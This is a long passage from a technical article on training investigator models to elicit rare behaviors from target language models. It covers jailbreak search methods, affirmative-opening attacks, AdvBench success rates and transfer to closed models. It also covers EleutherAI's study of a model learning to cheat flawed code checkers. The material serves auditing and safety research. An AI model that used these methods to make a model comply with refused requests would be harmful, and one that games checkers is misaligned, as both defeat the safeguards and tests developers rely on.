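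The main danger for the propensity bound is a proposal that produces responses which show the behavior but which the target would practically never write. If a tenth of the 75/25 proposal's responses in the example were like this, the bound would fall from −7.13 to about −20, although the target is unchanged. Leaving out responses that the target would write lowers the bound much less. A proposal that covers only half of the target's probability on successful responses, in the right proportions, lowers it by $\log 2 = 0.69$, and one that covers a tenth lowers it by 2.3.

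A proposal with a tight bound may therefore miss some kinds of the behavior entirely. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, wanted to find as many kinds of bad output as possible, so they trained their proposal to minimize the divergence in the other direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^* \,\|\, q)$, which heavily penalizes omissions. In limited tests, they found that a hard threshold on the score worked less well than an exponential weight. They suspect this is partly because a threshold gives no signal when no sample passes it.

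*Estimating Tail Risks* limits the mismatch by mixing some of the target's probabilities into the proposal at every token. It can also sample only the opening from the proposal and the rest from the target, so that the log-probabilities of the later tokens cancel. In the 200-token example, switching to the target after 20 tokens would shrink the correction from −139 to −14, if the target continued the behavior.

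Burzyński and colleagues counted every token in the correction, and they report that Transluce's implementation capped it at 64 tokens. A cap reduces the noise from long responses, but the result is no longer strictly a lower bound, because the uncounted tokens also came from the proposal.

### The weight and the better of two

The weight $\lambda$ sets how many units of log-probability one point of judge score is worth. If both models refuse a prompt, the score is −100 and the correction is near zero, so with $\lambda = 1.1$ the reward is about −110. Suppose a second prompt leads the proposal to write a perfect response, but has the correction of −139 from above. Its reward is −139, so the first prompt gets the higher reward even though it elicits nothing. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the reward for the refusal falls to about −150 and the second prompt gets the higher reward. But if $\lambda$ is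 too large, the correction hardly matters and the investigator learns to write prompts that work on the proposal instead of the target.

The right value can be hard to find. Burzyński and colleagues tried 17 settings on one request that the target was trained to refuse, and only two produced any successful responses from the original target. Both of these settings combined the proposal's response with a response from the target.

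This combined version addresses a weakness of the plain bound, which gives no direct credit when the target starts to show the behavior. The auditor samples one response from each model and computes a reward for each response. For the target's response, the correction is zero, so the reward is just $\lambda S$. The investigator receives the larger of the two rewards, minus $\log 2$.

The subtraction is needed because a maximum favors lucky draws. In the two-response example, the better of two draws from the half-and-half proposal averages −7.00, above the true value of −7.13. To see why $\log 2$ is enough, let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the exponentials of the two rewards. Each has an expected value of $e^{V}$ if the proposal covers all the target's responses, and so does their mean. The mean of two positive numbers is at least half the larger one, so

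$$\max(\log w_1, \log w_2) - \log 2 \;\le\; \log\frac{w_1 + w_2}{2}.$$

By Jensen's inequality, the average of the right side is at most $V$, so the average of the left side is too. In the example, subtracting $\log 2$ gives −7.69, which is below the true value.

If every prompt loses the same $\log 2$, GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group's average. The constant could matter in Transluce's released code, which uses the combined reward only if the target's own response scores above a threshold, so prompts on either side of the threshold get different formulas.

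### The bound as a measurement

A high propensity bound is evidence that the target can show the behavior, but a low one may only mean that the proposal was poor. This is a drawback for a safety audit. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that audits of catastrophic risks may prefer methods that err toward overestimation, and a lower bound errs toward underestimation.

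Importance sampling uses the same quantities but averages the weights before taking a logarithm, so in theory it has no shortfall when the proposal can produce every response the target can. *Estimating Tail Risks* tested it on 313 harmful requests and five open-weight models. Estimates from 1,000 proposal responses per request generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 responses sampled from the target itself. The comparison left out requests for which none of the target's 10,000 responses were harmful, so it covers the rarest cases poorly.

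EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, got a much worse result in *Early Indicators of Reward Hacking via Reasoning Interpolation*. The behavior was cheating on programming problems by writing solutions that pass a flawed checker but fail a sound one. The researchers fine-tuned an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20b, on examples of this cheating and saved checkpoints as it became more common. They wanted to know whether importance sampling could detect the increase early.

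For the proposal, they fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the donor, on exploitative solutions without reasoning. They had the donor reason before answering and used the opening words of its reasoning as a prefix for the first model, which wrote the rest. They weighted each successful exploit by the prefix's probability under the first model divided by its probability under the donor. To check the estimates, they also sampled the first model without prefixes, 64 times per problem at the early checkpoints.

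| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

The first estimate is about 100,000 times lower than the measured rate, although that rate comes from only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. The early estimates depended mostly on a few successes with very uneven weights. The late estimates exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability and shows how unstable the weights were.

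EleutherAI traced much of the early error to the proposal. The donor's reasoning usually turned to the exploit almost immediately, but at checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 real exploits followed reasoning with no exploit-related words. The model had written these exploits more or less by accident, and the prefixes almost never contained reasoning of this kind. By checkpoint 44, the share had fallen to 16.7%, and the estimates were much more accurate.

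A propensity bound with the same proposal would be even lower on average, by Jensen's inequality. Refusals may be an easier case, because weakening a model's tendency to refuse could leave the rest of its response mostly unchanged. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by sampling from the target instead of a proposal, and it shifts the sampling budget toward promising partial responses as they develop.

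The trend in EleutherAI's estimates was more useful than their size. The researchers fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether a type of exploit would ever exceed a 10% rate. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a case that exceeded 10% gets a higher score than one that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.90 with the first two evaluated checkpoints and 1.00 with the first three. The log-probability of example exploits, a string reward, did no better than guessing, at 0.50 and 0.45. However, those strings came directly after the problem, which is unnatural for a model that normally reasons first.

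The perfect score comes from an easy test with 16 cases. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the method mostly needed to recognize which model had trained on them. EleutherAI says this is far easier than predicting exploits within a single reinforcement learning run.

An investigator learns by comparing individual prompts, so it also needs the estimate to rank them correctly, which is harder than following a long-run trend. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the measured exploit rate rose by half while the estimate fell a thousandfold. If two prompts differed in the same way, the reward would favor the one with the lower exploit rate by about 7 units of log-probability.

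## What happens when the goal is a fixed string

Two years before Transluce published the propensity bound, researchers were already searching for prompts by raising the log-probability of a fixed string. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, wanted text that makes a model comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse. They minimized

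$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p_m(y_{\text{open}} \mid x),$$

where $y_{\text{open}}$ is a fixed opening in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. They decided against using a complete answer as the goal, because a request has many suitable answers and the target may be more likely to give one of the others. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted text that would work on many. They expected that once the target had begun to agree, it would go on to answer.

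Pfau, Infanger and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors Using Reverse Language Models*, trained a model on text with its tokens in reverse order. Given a string, the model can generate prompts that would plausibly precede it. Using a reverse model with 160 million parameters to guide the search for prompts, they made toxic continuations more probable in a target model of the same size than Zou and colleagues' method did. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, trained reverse models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

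Bayes' rule connects the two approaches:

$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(y \mid x)\,p(x).$$

The loss above uses only the first factor on the right, the probability of the string given the prompt. A reverse model estimates the left side, which also depends on how natural the prompt is. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in *BayesPrompt*, using 371 harmless trivia answers. When they optimized the first factor alone, the search often found gibberish that made the answer more probable than the real question did. Adding $\log p(x)$ to the objective still gave gibberish if the search started from random tokens. Starting from a reverse model's suggestion made the prompts more fluent with every method they tried. A likelihood reward therefore benefits from a sensible starting point, which Li and colleagues provide with supervised training.

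### Three stages of training

Li and colleagues first collect prompts from a dataset and record the target's response to each. They then train the investigator to predict the prompt from the response. Collecting these examples takes little compute, since running the target on a prompt is much easier than finding a prompt that produces a given response. The examples also come from the target under study, whereas the reverse model of Pfau and colleagues learned what precedes a string in text generally.

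The second stage is DPO on pairs of prompts ranked by string log-likelihood. Li and colleagues show that this approximately maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_m(y \mid x)\right] + \beta\left[H(p_\theta) - H(p_\theta, p_m)\right].$$

The entropy $H(p_\theta)$ favors variety among the prompts, and $-H(p_\theta, p_m)$ favors prompts that are probable under the target. A single number, $\beta$, controls the weight of both terms, so the auditor can't put more weight on variety without also putting more on probability under the target.

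The third stage removes this restriction with a procedure based on the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an optimization method from 1956. Each round restarts DPO from the supervised investigator, with the reward

$$r_i(x,y) = \log p_m(y \mid x) - \lambda \log \bar p_{i-1}(x \mid y),$$

where $\bar p_{i-1}$ is a mixture of the investigators from earlier rounds. The second term favors prompts that those investigators would rarely write. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and one prompt gives the string a log-likelihood of −10, while the earlier investigators give the prompt itself a log-probability of −20. Its reward is $-10 + 10 = 0$. Another prompt has a worse string log-likelihood of −15, but the earlier investigators give it a log-probability of −60, so its reward is $-15 + 30 = 15$ and it wins the comparison. After the last round, the final investigator is an equal mixture of all the rounds.

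### Passages from ordinary text

Li and colleagues tested the whole procedure on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has no chat training. They took 64-token extracts from web pages, had the model continue them, and used the continuations as goals. Every goal therefore had at least one prompt known to produce it. The investigator, another copy of the same model, trained on a million prompt-continuation pairs and then practiced on 25,000 goal strings without seeing the original prompts. The test used 4,096 strings.

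| Investigator | Average log-likelihood | Log-likelihood with the best sampled prompt | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

The log-likelihoods are probably averages per token. If −1.229 were a total, the supervised investigator would typically get the target to reproduce an entire passage with a probability of 0.29, which is hard to reconcile with the description of its prompts as merely on the right topic. If the figures are per-token averages, DPO raised the typical probability of a 60-token passage from about $10^{-32}$ to $10^{-24}$, an improvement that a judge checking sampled responses for exact matches would not have detected.

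DPO also cut the entropy by more than half. The second round recovered variety, but its average log-likelihood was worse than after supervised training alone, because the penalty pushed the investigator away from what had worked. The combined investigator's average log-likelihood and entropy equal the means of the four rounds, so DPO alone is better for an auditor who wants a single prompt per string. The combined investigator is better for an auditor who can draw many prompts and keep the best. Its best-prompt score of −0.528 beats that of every individual round, presumably because different strings call for different approaches.

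### Strings the target should not produce

A harder test used 574 strings that a chat model should not produce, taken from AdvBench, a benchmark from Zou and colleagues. An attempt succeeded only if the target wrote the exact string when always choosing its most likely next token. Li and colleagues drew 25 prompts per string and kept the one with the highest log-likelihood. Supervised training alone succeeded on 2.6% of strings and DPO on 98.8%. The later rounds scored between 95.3% and 98.1%, and the mixture scored 97.7%.

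The supervised investigator did badly partly because it had learned from ordinary chat conversations, which contain few strings like these. If its successes were spread evenly over the strings, about one prompt in a thousand worked. Exact-match verdicts would then have tied on 99.8% of pairs, so DPO would have had almost no preferences to train on.

Li and colleagues did not train an investigator on exact-match verdicts for comparison. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) reports a similar contrast on a simpler task, in which the small model GPT-2 Large was trained to copy strings. Its average reward stayed near zero throughout training with a binary reward for exact matches, whereas it rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 with a graded reward based on embeddings (numerical representations of text). GPT-2 Large wrote the string itself instead of a prompt for another model, but here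 too the binary reward failed because exact matches were too rare.

The 98.8% is limited evidence of general skill because the investigator was trained on goals very close to those in the test. For DPO, Li and colleagues used 5,000 strings that a language model had written to imitate the test strings, with three real ones as examples each time. The investigator's prompts also worked much less well on other models, succeeding on 75.8% of the strings with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but on only about 10% with GPT-4o and 12% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An auditor can therefore train an investigator against an open-weight model and try its prompts on a closed one, but they may succeed much less often.

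Li and colleagues ran DPO for up to 15 iterations and kept the best one, because the log-likelihood rose at first but could then fall sharply as the investigator began to write gibberish. They think the cause was a lack of variety in the training pairs. DPO may have made this worse, because it treats even tiny differences in reward between near-identical prompts as full preferences. The reward was still dense by then, but those differences may no longer have been useful for improving the investigator.

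### Asking for the string

The simplest way to make a string likely is to put it in the prompt. If the goal is "over the lazy dog", the investigator can ask the target to repeat those words. Li and colleagues found that some DPO runs produced mostly prompts of this kind. These prompts solve the problem as they posed it, but reveal little about the target beyond its ability to copy.

On ordinary passages, the Frank–Wolfe rounds found alternatives, such as text that leads naturally into the passage. On the AdvBench strings, they seem to have found mainly new ways to ask for the string, since the example prompts from all four rounds contain it. Entropy rose from 0.107 in the first round to 1.697 in the fourth, so the penalty increased variety without clearly changing the strategy. The high success rates therefore mostly measure whether the target will copy an objectionable sentence on request.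 A developer may want to know that, but copying the sentence is a much milder failure than producing it unprompted.

Researchers who study whether models have memorized their training data face the same problem. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, point out that if a string counts as memorized whenever some prompt elicits it, any string might qualify, because the prompt can include it. They propose the ratio

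$$\frac{|y|}{|x^*|},$$

where $|y|$ is the string's length in tokens and $x^*$ is the shortest prompt that elicits it exactly. They count a string as memorized if the ratio exceeds 1, which a prompt containing the whole string can't achieve.

A similar limit could stop an investigator from asking for repetition, but it would also rule out many natural prompts for short strings. It would still allow some trivial prompts, since a request to count to 1,000 is far shorter than the result. *GPS* (2025), which trains a model to write prompts that help another model solve problems, instead has a judge read each prompt and subtracts 1 from the reward if the prompt gives away the answer. The auditor could do the same here, but the reward, which had not needed a judge, would then be subject to a judge's mistakes.

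### Openings without the behavior

AdvBench also contains requests that a model should refuse. For these, Li and colleagues followed Zou and colleagues and used an affirmative opening as the string. The probability of an opening adds up the probabilities of everything that could follow it:

$$p_m(y_{\text{open}} \mid x) = \sum_{c} p_m(y_{\text{open}}\,c \mid x),$$

where $c$ ranges over all continuations, including harmless ones. A complete string that shows the behavior at least gives a lower bound on the elicitation probability. An opening gives no bound in either direction, because the target can write the opening without the behavior and can show the behavior after a different opening.

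In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) optimized prompts to elicit the usual opening from four models and labeled 800 responses by hand. About 90% of the attempts failed. Prompts that made the opening more likely led to fewer outright refusals but more responses that were incomplete or didn't really address the request, so the failure rate stayed above 80%. To check whether weak search was the cause, they fixed the opening in place, which reduces its loss to zero, and the failure rate remained high.

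*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the search raised the probability of the fixed opening above 60%, but the target model then completed the response harmlessly. The paper calls the objective inconsistent, meaning that a prompt can score better without being more successful.

Li and colleagues dealt with this by adding a judge's score from 1 to 10 to the DPO reward. The judge, a Llama 3.1 8B model, scored up to 256 tokens of the target's response. On 50 requests, the success rate with the best of 25 prompts rose from 42% after supervised training to 98% after DPO, according to a GPT-4 grader that they say produces some false positives. They report no run without the judge, so its contribution is unknown. However, a comparison of investigator sizes suggests that making the opening likely was not enough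 to ensure success. Investigators with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters both made the opening nearly certain, with average log-likelihoods of −0.0019 and −0.00067, but their success rates were 84% and 100%.

Geisler and colleagues used the judge's score as the objective. Their method samples several responses to a prompt, scores them, and changes the prompt to make the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely. With the search otherwise unchanged, this roughly doubled the success rate on two small Llama models. It raised the rate from 2% to 50% on a version of Llama 3 with an additional defense.

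However, successful responses were rare at the start, so they also scored a fixed affirmative response or one saved from an earlier success. The fixed string guided the search early on, and the judge's scores corrected its direction as the target's own responses changed. Zhu and colleagues kept the fixed-string objective but chose openings that the target was likely to write and to follow with a complete answer. On Llama 3, this raised the success rate from 16% to 70%.

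### Strings as a test of search

Exact strings are good tests of a search method because success is unambiguous and partial progress is measurable. *Claudini* (2026), in which AI agents design prompt-search algorithms, uses random token sequences as goals for this reason. These sequences have no meaning for the search to exploit, so the results measure the quality of the optimizer. The AdvBench strings test search less cleanly, since asking the model to repeat the string works for nearly all of them. Even so, the rise from 2.6% to 98.8% is strong evidence that log-likelihood can train an investigator that almost never succeeds at first.

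The string experiments provide much weaker evidence about behaviors with no single wording, such as the misconception about veins, because their reward is the log-probability of the same event that counts as success.

Even on tasks with fixed answers, log-likelihood can be a worse guide than accuracy once the model often succeeds. *GFlowPO* (2026) sampled 1,000 prompts for six text-classification tasks. On all six, the log-likelihood of the correct training answers predicted a prompt's accuracy on new examples less well than the share of training answers the model got right. The method therefore uses accuracy as its reward.

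When the goal is a rubric, Li and colleagues first train a model to write responses that the judge scores highly, then search for prompts that elicit those exact responses. This worked better than optimizing prompts directly on the judge's score. The investigator keeps a dense reward, but each search aims for one wording, chosen before the target has produced any response.

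## Making the judge's score finer

An auditor who doesn't want to commit to one wording can let the target write its own responses and have a judge score them. To get a finer score than yes or no, the auditor can use the probabilities the judge assigns to those two answers, or split the rubric into several criteria and give credit for each one a response meets.

### The probability of "Yes"

The rubric reward of Li and colleagues, written for a rubric $R$ and a response $y$, is

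$$s(y) = \log p_v(\text{Yes} \mid R, y),$$

where $p_v$ is the judge. Suppose the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.0001 for one response and 0.01 for another. Its verdict is "No" both times, but the score rises from −9.2 to −4.6. Going from 0.01 to certainty adds another 4.6, so half of the possible improvement comes while the judge still strongly favors "No".

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to questions from many subjects, defines a similar reward without the logarithm. The judge writes 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reward is the probability of 1. On this scale, the first rise adds about 0.01 to the reward and the second adds 0.99. As with string rewards, the choice between the two versions matters for GRPO but not for DPO.

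Neither version measures the elicitation probability. Li and colleagues had the target choose its most likely next token at every step, so each prompt always produced the same response. A "Yes" probability of 0.3 reflects the judge's uncertainty about that response and doesn't mean 30% of the target's responses would show the behavior.

A judge with a strong bias toward "No" may still provide a useful reward. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) describes models that choose the same label almost every time, although their scores for the labels still contain evidence about the right one. A constant correction can recover that evidence, but an investigator may not need the correction. If the bias divides every small "Yes" probability by ten, it lowers every score by 2.3, which changes nothing for DPO or GRPO. A bias that varies between responses, for example with their length, is more harmful.

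### The average rating

When the judge gives a rating instead of a yes or no, the auditor can average the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\bar s(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k \; p_v(k \mid R, y).$$

Suppose the judge rates one response 1 with probability 0.90 and 2 with probability 0.10. It rates another response 1 with probability 0.60, 2 with probability 0.25 and 5 with probability 0.15. The most likely rating is 1 in both cases, but the expected ratings are 1.10 and 1.85. Li and colleagues' 1-to-10 judge, which kept only the most likely rating, would have given both responses a 1.

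The calculation can go wrong when a rating takes more than one token. Some models write numbers digit by digit, so 1 and 10 begin with the same token. An auditor who reads only the first token's probabilities would confuse the lowest rating with the highest. A scale from 1 to 9 avoids this.

A written rating can also differ from the judge's most probable rating, as *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) points out in a study of how models rate general statements. On a scale from 0 to 100, a judge might give 90 a probability of 0.3 and spread 0.5 over the numbers from 70 to 79. If it writes one digit at a time and always picks the most likely token, it starts with a 7, even though 90 is the most probable rating. In the study, the correlation between written and expected ratings ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 across models and questions.

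### Agreement with human labels

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether the expected rating is more accurate than the most likely one. They gave four judges pairs of responses with recorded human preferences, and counted a tie as half right. The expected rating was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons across judges, prompt formats and datasets. When the judges rated each response separately from 1 to 9 without reasoning first, using the expected rating raised accuracy on the RewardBench dataset from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

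Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. Llama's most likely ratings tied on 35% of the pairs, and on those pairs the expected rating was higher for the preferred response 69% of the time. Guessing at random would be right half the time, so breaking the ties this way adds about 6.7 percentage points to overall accuracy. Where the most likely ratings differed, the two methods were about equally accurate.

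A longer scale did not solve the problem of ties. With 99 possible ratings instead of 9, the most likely ratings still tied on 24% of Llama's pairs, and GPT-4o's ties rose from 17% to 20%. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges agreed with people most closely on a scale from 0 to 5. An auditor may therefore do better with the judge's probabilities for each rating on a short scale than with a single number out of 100.

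*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) also tested the probability of "yes" when the judge is asked whether a response is good. In each cell below, the first number is the average accuracy on pairs, with ties between written scores broken at random, and the second is the average correlation with ratings from people or GPT-4.

| Judge | Written rating, 1–10 | Expected rating | Probability of "yes" |
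|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74%, 0.59 | 80%, 0.59 | 76%, 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76%, 0.61 | 80%, 0.60 | 75%, 0.53 |
| Selene-1 70B | 78%, 0.63 | 82%, 0.64 | 74%, 0.52 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.29 | 78%, 0.46 |

For the first three judges, the expected rating was better at choosing between two responses but no better at matching the ratings. Those ratings come from 5-point scales, which may favor written ratings. The probability of "yes", which is closest to Li and colleagues' score, has weaker support. It made two judges better at choosing between responses and two worse, and it correlated less well with the ratings for all four. Girrbach and colleagues found that it was usually close to 0 or 1. Taking the logarithm would spread out the values near 0 but would not correct any that were in the wrong order.

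A further test by Girrbach and colleagues is closer to what GRPO needs, because it ranks a whole group of responses. They collected responses from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and compared each judge's ranking with GPT-5 Mini's. When expected ratings replaced written ones, the rank correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama and from 0.40 to 0.48 for Selene. For Qwen3 14B it fell from 0.40 to −0.15, so using those expected ratings as a reward would have pushed training slightly in the wrong direction. They attribute the drop to poorly calibrated probabilities. Tokenization may also have contributed, since Qwen models split 10 into two tokens, 1 and 0.

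Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging, failed completely with both probability methods because it didn't follow the instruction to answer with only a number or a "yes" or "no". A linear classifier trained on its internal activations still reached 73% on pairs, against 66% for its written ratings. Training the classifier requires open weights and labeled pairs. An auditor needs some labeled responses anyway, to check whether a judge's probabilities are usable before training an investigator on them.

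Extracting a finer score doesn't make a judge good at a task it is bad at. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared the scores of two locally run judges with human ratings of text written by GPT-2, an early language model. The correlation was 0.275 for Llama 3 8B and 0.340 for the other judge, so the scores accounted for only about 8% and 12% of the variation in the human ratings.

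These studies mostly cover ordinary responses of varying quality. Girrbach and colleagues found that judges gave even the worse response in a pair a high rating. When an investigator is looking for a rare behavior, nearly every response fails and should score low. Accuracy in comparing good responses is only indirect evidence that a judge can identify which of two failed responses came closer to the behavior.

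### Reasoning before the answer

Auditors often ask a judge to explain its reasoning before it answers, which can improve the verdict on a difficult rubric. But this also makes the judge's probabilities less informative, because once the judge has written that a response is a refusal, it is almost certain to answer "No".

Wang and colleagues measured this effect with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On RewardBench, reasoning reduced the standard deviation of GPT-4o's rating distribution from 0.103 to 0.039, and of Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.101 to 0.060. Reasoning narrowed the distribution for both models in every prompt format and on both datasets.

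Reasoning also lowered the accuracy of Llama's expected rating, from 79.3% to 72.7%. For GPT-4o the drop was small, from 88.0% to 87.4%. Reasoning did help the smaller models choose directly between two responses. Without it, Prometheus 2's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on one dataset. These judges wrote only brief explanations, and Wang and colleagues did not test how the narrower distributions affect reinforcement learning.

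Two other papers suggest that the problem extends beyond judging. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that a base model's confidence is well calibrated when the model can predict, from the question alone, how its final answers would be distributed. The theory implies that reasoning can break calibration by making that distribution hard to predict. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that more reasoning can make small models more confident without a matching gain in accuracy.

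If $z$ is the reasoning that the judge writes, the overall probability of "Yes" is an average over everything it might have written:

$$p_v(\text{Yes} \mid R, y) = \sum_z p_v(z \mid R, y)\; p_v(\text{Yes} \mid R, y, z).$$

Suppose the judge's reasoning ends in a confident "Yes" a tenth of the time and a confident "No" otherwise. A single run then gives a score near 0 or near 1, while the average over many runs approaches 0.1. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the average of five sampled scores correlated better with human ratings than a single score generated from the most likely tokens, whether or not the judge reasoned first. Averaging also works when the judge returns only text.

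However, averaging can't recover very small probabilities. If the judge's reasoning leads to "Yes" once in 10,000 runs, an average over 20 runs will almost always be zero. The scores are then as sparse as the verdicts they were meant to replace. To tell 0.0001 from 0.01, the auditor needs a judge that answers without reasoning first, and such a judge may be less accurate on a complicated rubric.

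### Partial credit

Splitting the rubric into criteria gives a graded score without using the judge's probabilities. The simplest method is to add up the criteria that a response meets. Transluce used additive credit in a judge with six criteria in September 2025. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, use it to train models to follow instructions with several requirements. With $K$ criteria, and $J_k = 1$ when the judge decides that a response meets criterion $k$, the reward is

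$$\bar J = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_k.$$

If a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", a response that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3 instead of the zero a strict judge would give it.

Averaging also reduces noise. If the judge's mistakes on different criteria are independent, the variance of the average is at most $1/(4K)$, or about 0.04 for six criteria, while a single yes-or-no judgment can have a variance of 0.25. In practice the mistakes may be correlated, which reduces the benefit. Dash and colleagues also show when partial credit does more harm than good. For a response that fails overall, the checklist is certain to give a more accurate update than a single verdict if

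$$\left(1 - q' + (p' + q' - 1)\,\Delta\right)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \;\le\; 1 - q.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the share of criteria that the response really meets, $p'$ and $q'$ are the judge's chances of correctly accepting and correctly rejecting a criterion, and $q$ is the chance that a single overall verdict correctly rejects the response. With six criteria and $p' = q' = 0.95$, the left side is 0.08 for a response that meets one criterion, so the condition holds if the single verdict wrongly accepts such responses at least 8% of the time. For a response that meets five, that figure rises to 68%, so partial credit is most misleading for responses that meet nearly all the criteria.

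The comparison treats the update from a flawless strict judge as ideal. When every attempt in a GRPO group fails, this update is zero, so the formula counts anything learned from partial successes as an error. But an auditor looking for a rare behavior uses the checklist to learn from those partial successes. In Dash and colleagues' experiments, checklist rewards raised scores on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that simple rules can check, by up to 11.1 percentage points.

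### Adding and multiplying

Additive credit can reward a response unrelated to the behavior. Suppose a judge checks six equally weighted criteria, two about the subject and four about qualities such as detail and the absence of a refusal. A detailed answer on the wrong subject could meet those four and earn 0.67. The investigator could then raise its reward by asking about a different subject.

Multiplying prevents this. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, have GPT-4.1 give each response three scores from 0 to 10, for how well it matches the goal ($a$), how harmful it is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$). The reward is

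$$\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}.$$

The table compares this product with a plain average of the same three scores, $(a+c+d)/30$, for four invented responses.

| Response | $a$ | $c$ | $d$ | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Detailed answer on another subject | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Vague answer on the right subject | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Complete success | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

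The average gives the off-topic answer and the vague but relevant one the same reward, so it doesn't train an investigator to prefer the relevant one. The product gives the off-topic answer a reward of zero.

However, the product brings back some of the sparsity. One more point of detail adds $a/200$, which is zero when $a = 0$, so the refusal and the off-topic answer get the same reward. The product also gives a middling response less than the average does. A response that scores 5 on all three criteria gets 0.25 instead of 0.5. An auditor could instead use an average that gives more weight to the criteria about the subject. This would keep the reward dense and reduce the average's main fault, although an off-topic answer would still get some reward.

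Bullwinkel and colleagues expected their product to be sparse early in training, so they added a second reward that grades the investigator's prompt. This reward is a score for faithfulness to the goal, multiplied by the sum of a fluency score and a score for following an assigned strategy. They normalize the two rewards separately within each group before combining them, because otherwise the one that varies less would have little influence. If every response in a group scores zero, the update comes entirely from the prompt reward.

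The full method raised a 14-billion-parameter investigator's single-prompt success rate against GPT-4.1 on AdvBench requests from 23.3% to 79.1%. A separate classifier decided what counted as success, so the measured gain does not depend on the judge used in training. But the prompt reward also changed the training, so this result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the product.

Nellessen and Kachman (2026) found in *David vs. Goliath* that removing a judge's graded score for the coherence of the investigator's approach lowered success on held-out tasks from 67.0% to 58.5%. Such scores can differ even when the target's responses don't, but the investigator can also raise them without changing the target's behavior.

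### When every response is a refusal

Judge-token probabilities and partial credit both grade the response the target wrote, so they help only if some failed responses are closer to the behavior than others. Suppose a full success occurs in one attempt out of 10,000 and a partial success in one out of 50. A group of 128 attempts has a 1.3% chance of containing a full success and a 92% chance of containing a partial one. If the target either refuses outright or complies fully, there are no partial successes to reward.

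When all the responses are refusals, the judge's probabilities still differ slightly, and GRPO magnifies the differences. Suppose four refusals get "Yes" probabilities of 0.00010, 0.00012, 0.00009 and 0.00011. Their logarithms range only from −9.3 to −9.0, but the advantages are about −0.4, +1.3, −1.4 and +0.5. The differences in probability may depend only on whether the target apologized before it refused.

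Taking the logarithm makes this worse. "Yes" probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05 differ by only 0.04, but their logarithms differ by 1.6. *RLPR* uses the same two values to argue against multiplying token probabilities.

Running the judge again doesn't remove this noise. A judge that answers immediately gives the same probability each time it reads the same refusal, so the error comes from the wording of the response. The auditor can measure the noise by sampling several responses to each prompt. If scores vary between prompts with variance $\sigma_b^2$ and between responses to the same prompt with variance $\sigma_w^2$, the share of the variance in the average of $k$ scores that comes from the prompts is

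$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/k}.$$

If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 between prompts and 0.3 within them, differences between prompts account for 10% of the variance in prompts' average scores with one response per prompt and 47% with eight. Even with eight responses, a consistent difference between two prompts might only mean that one of them gets politer refusals.

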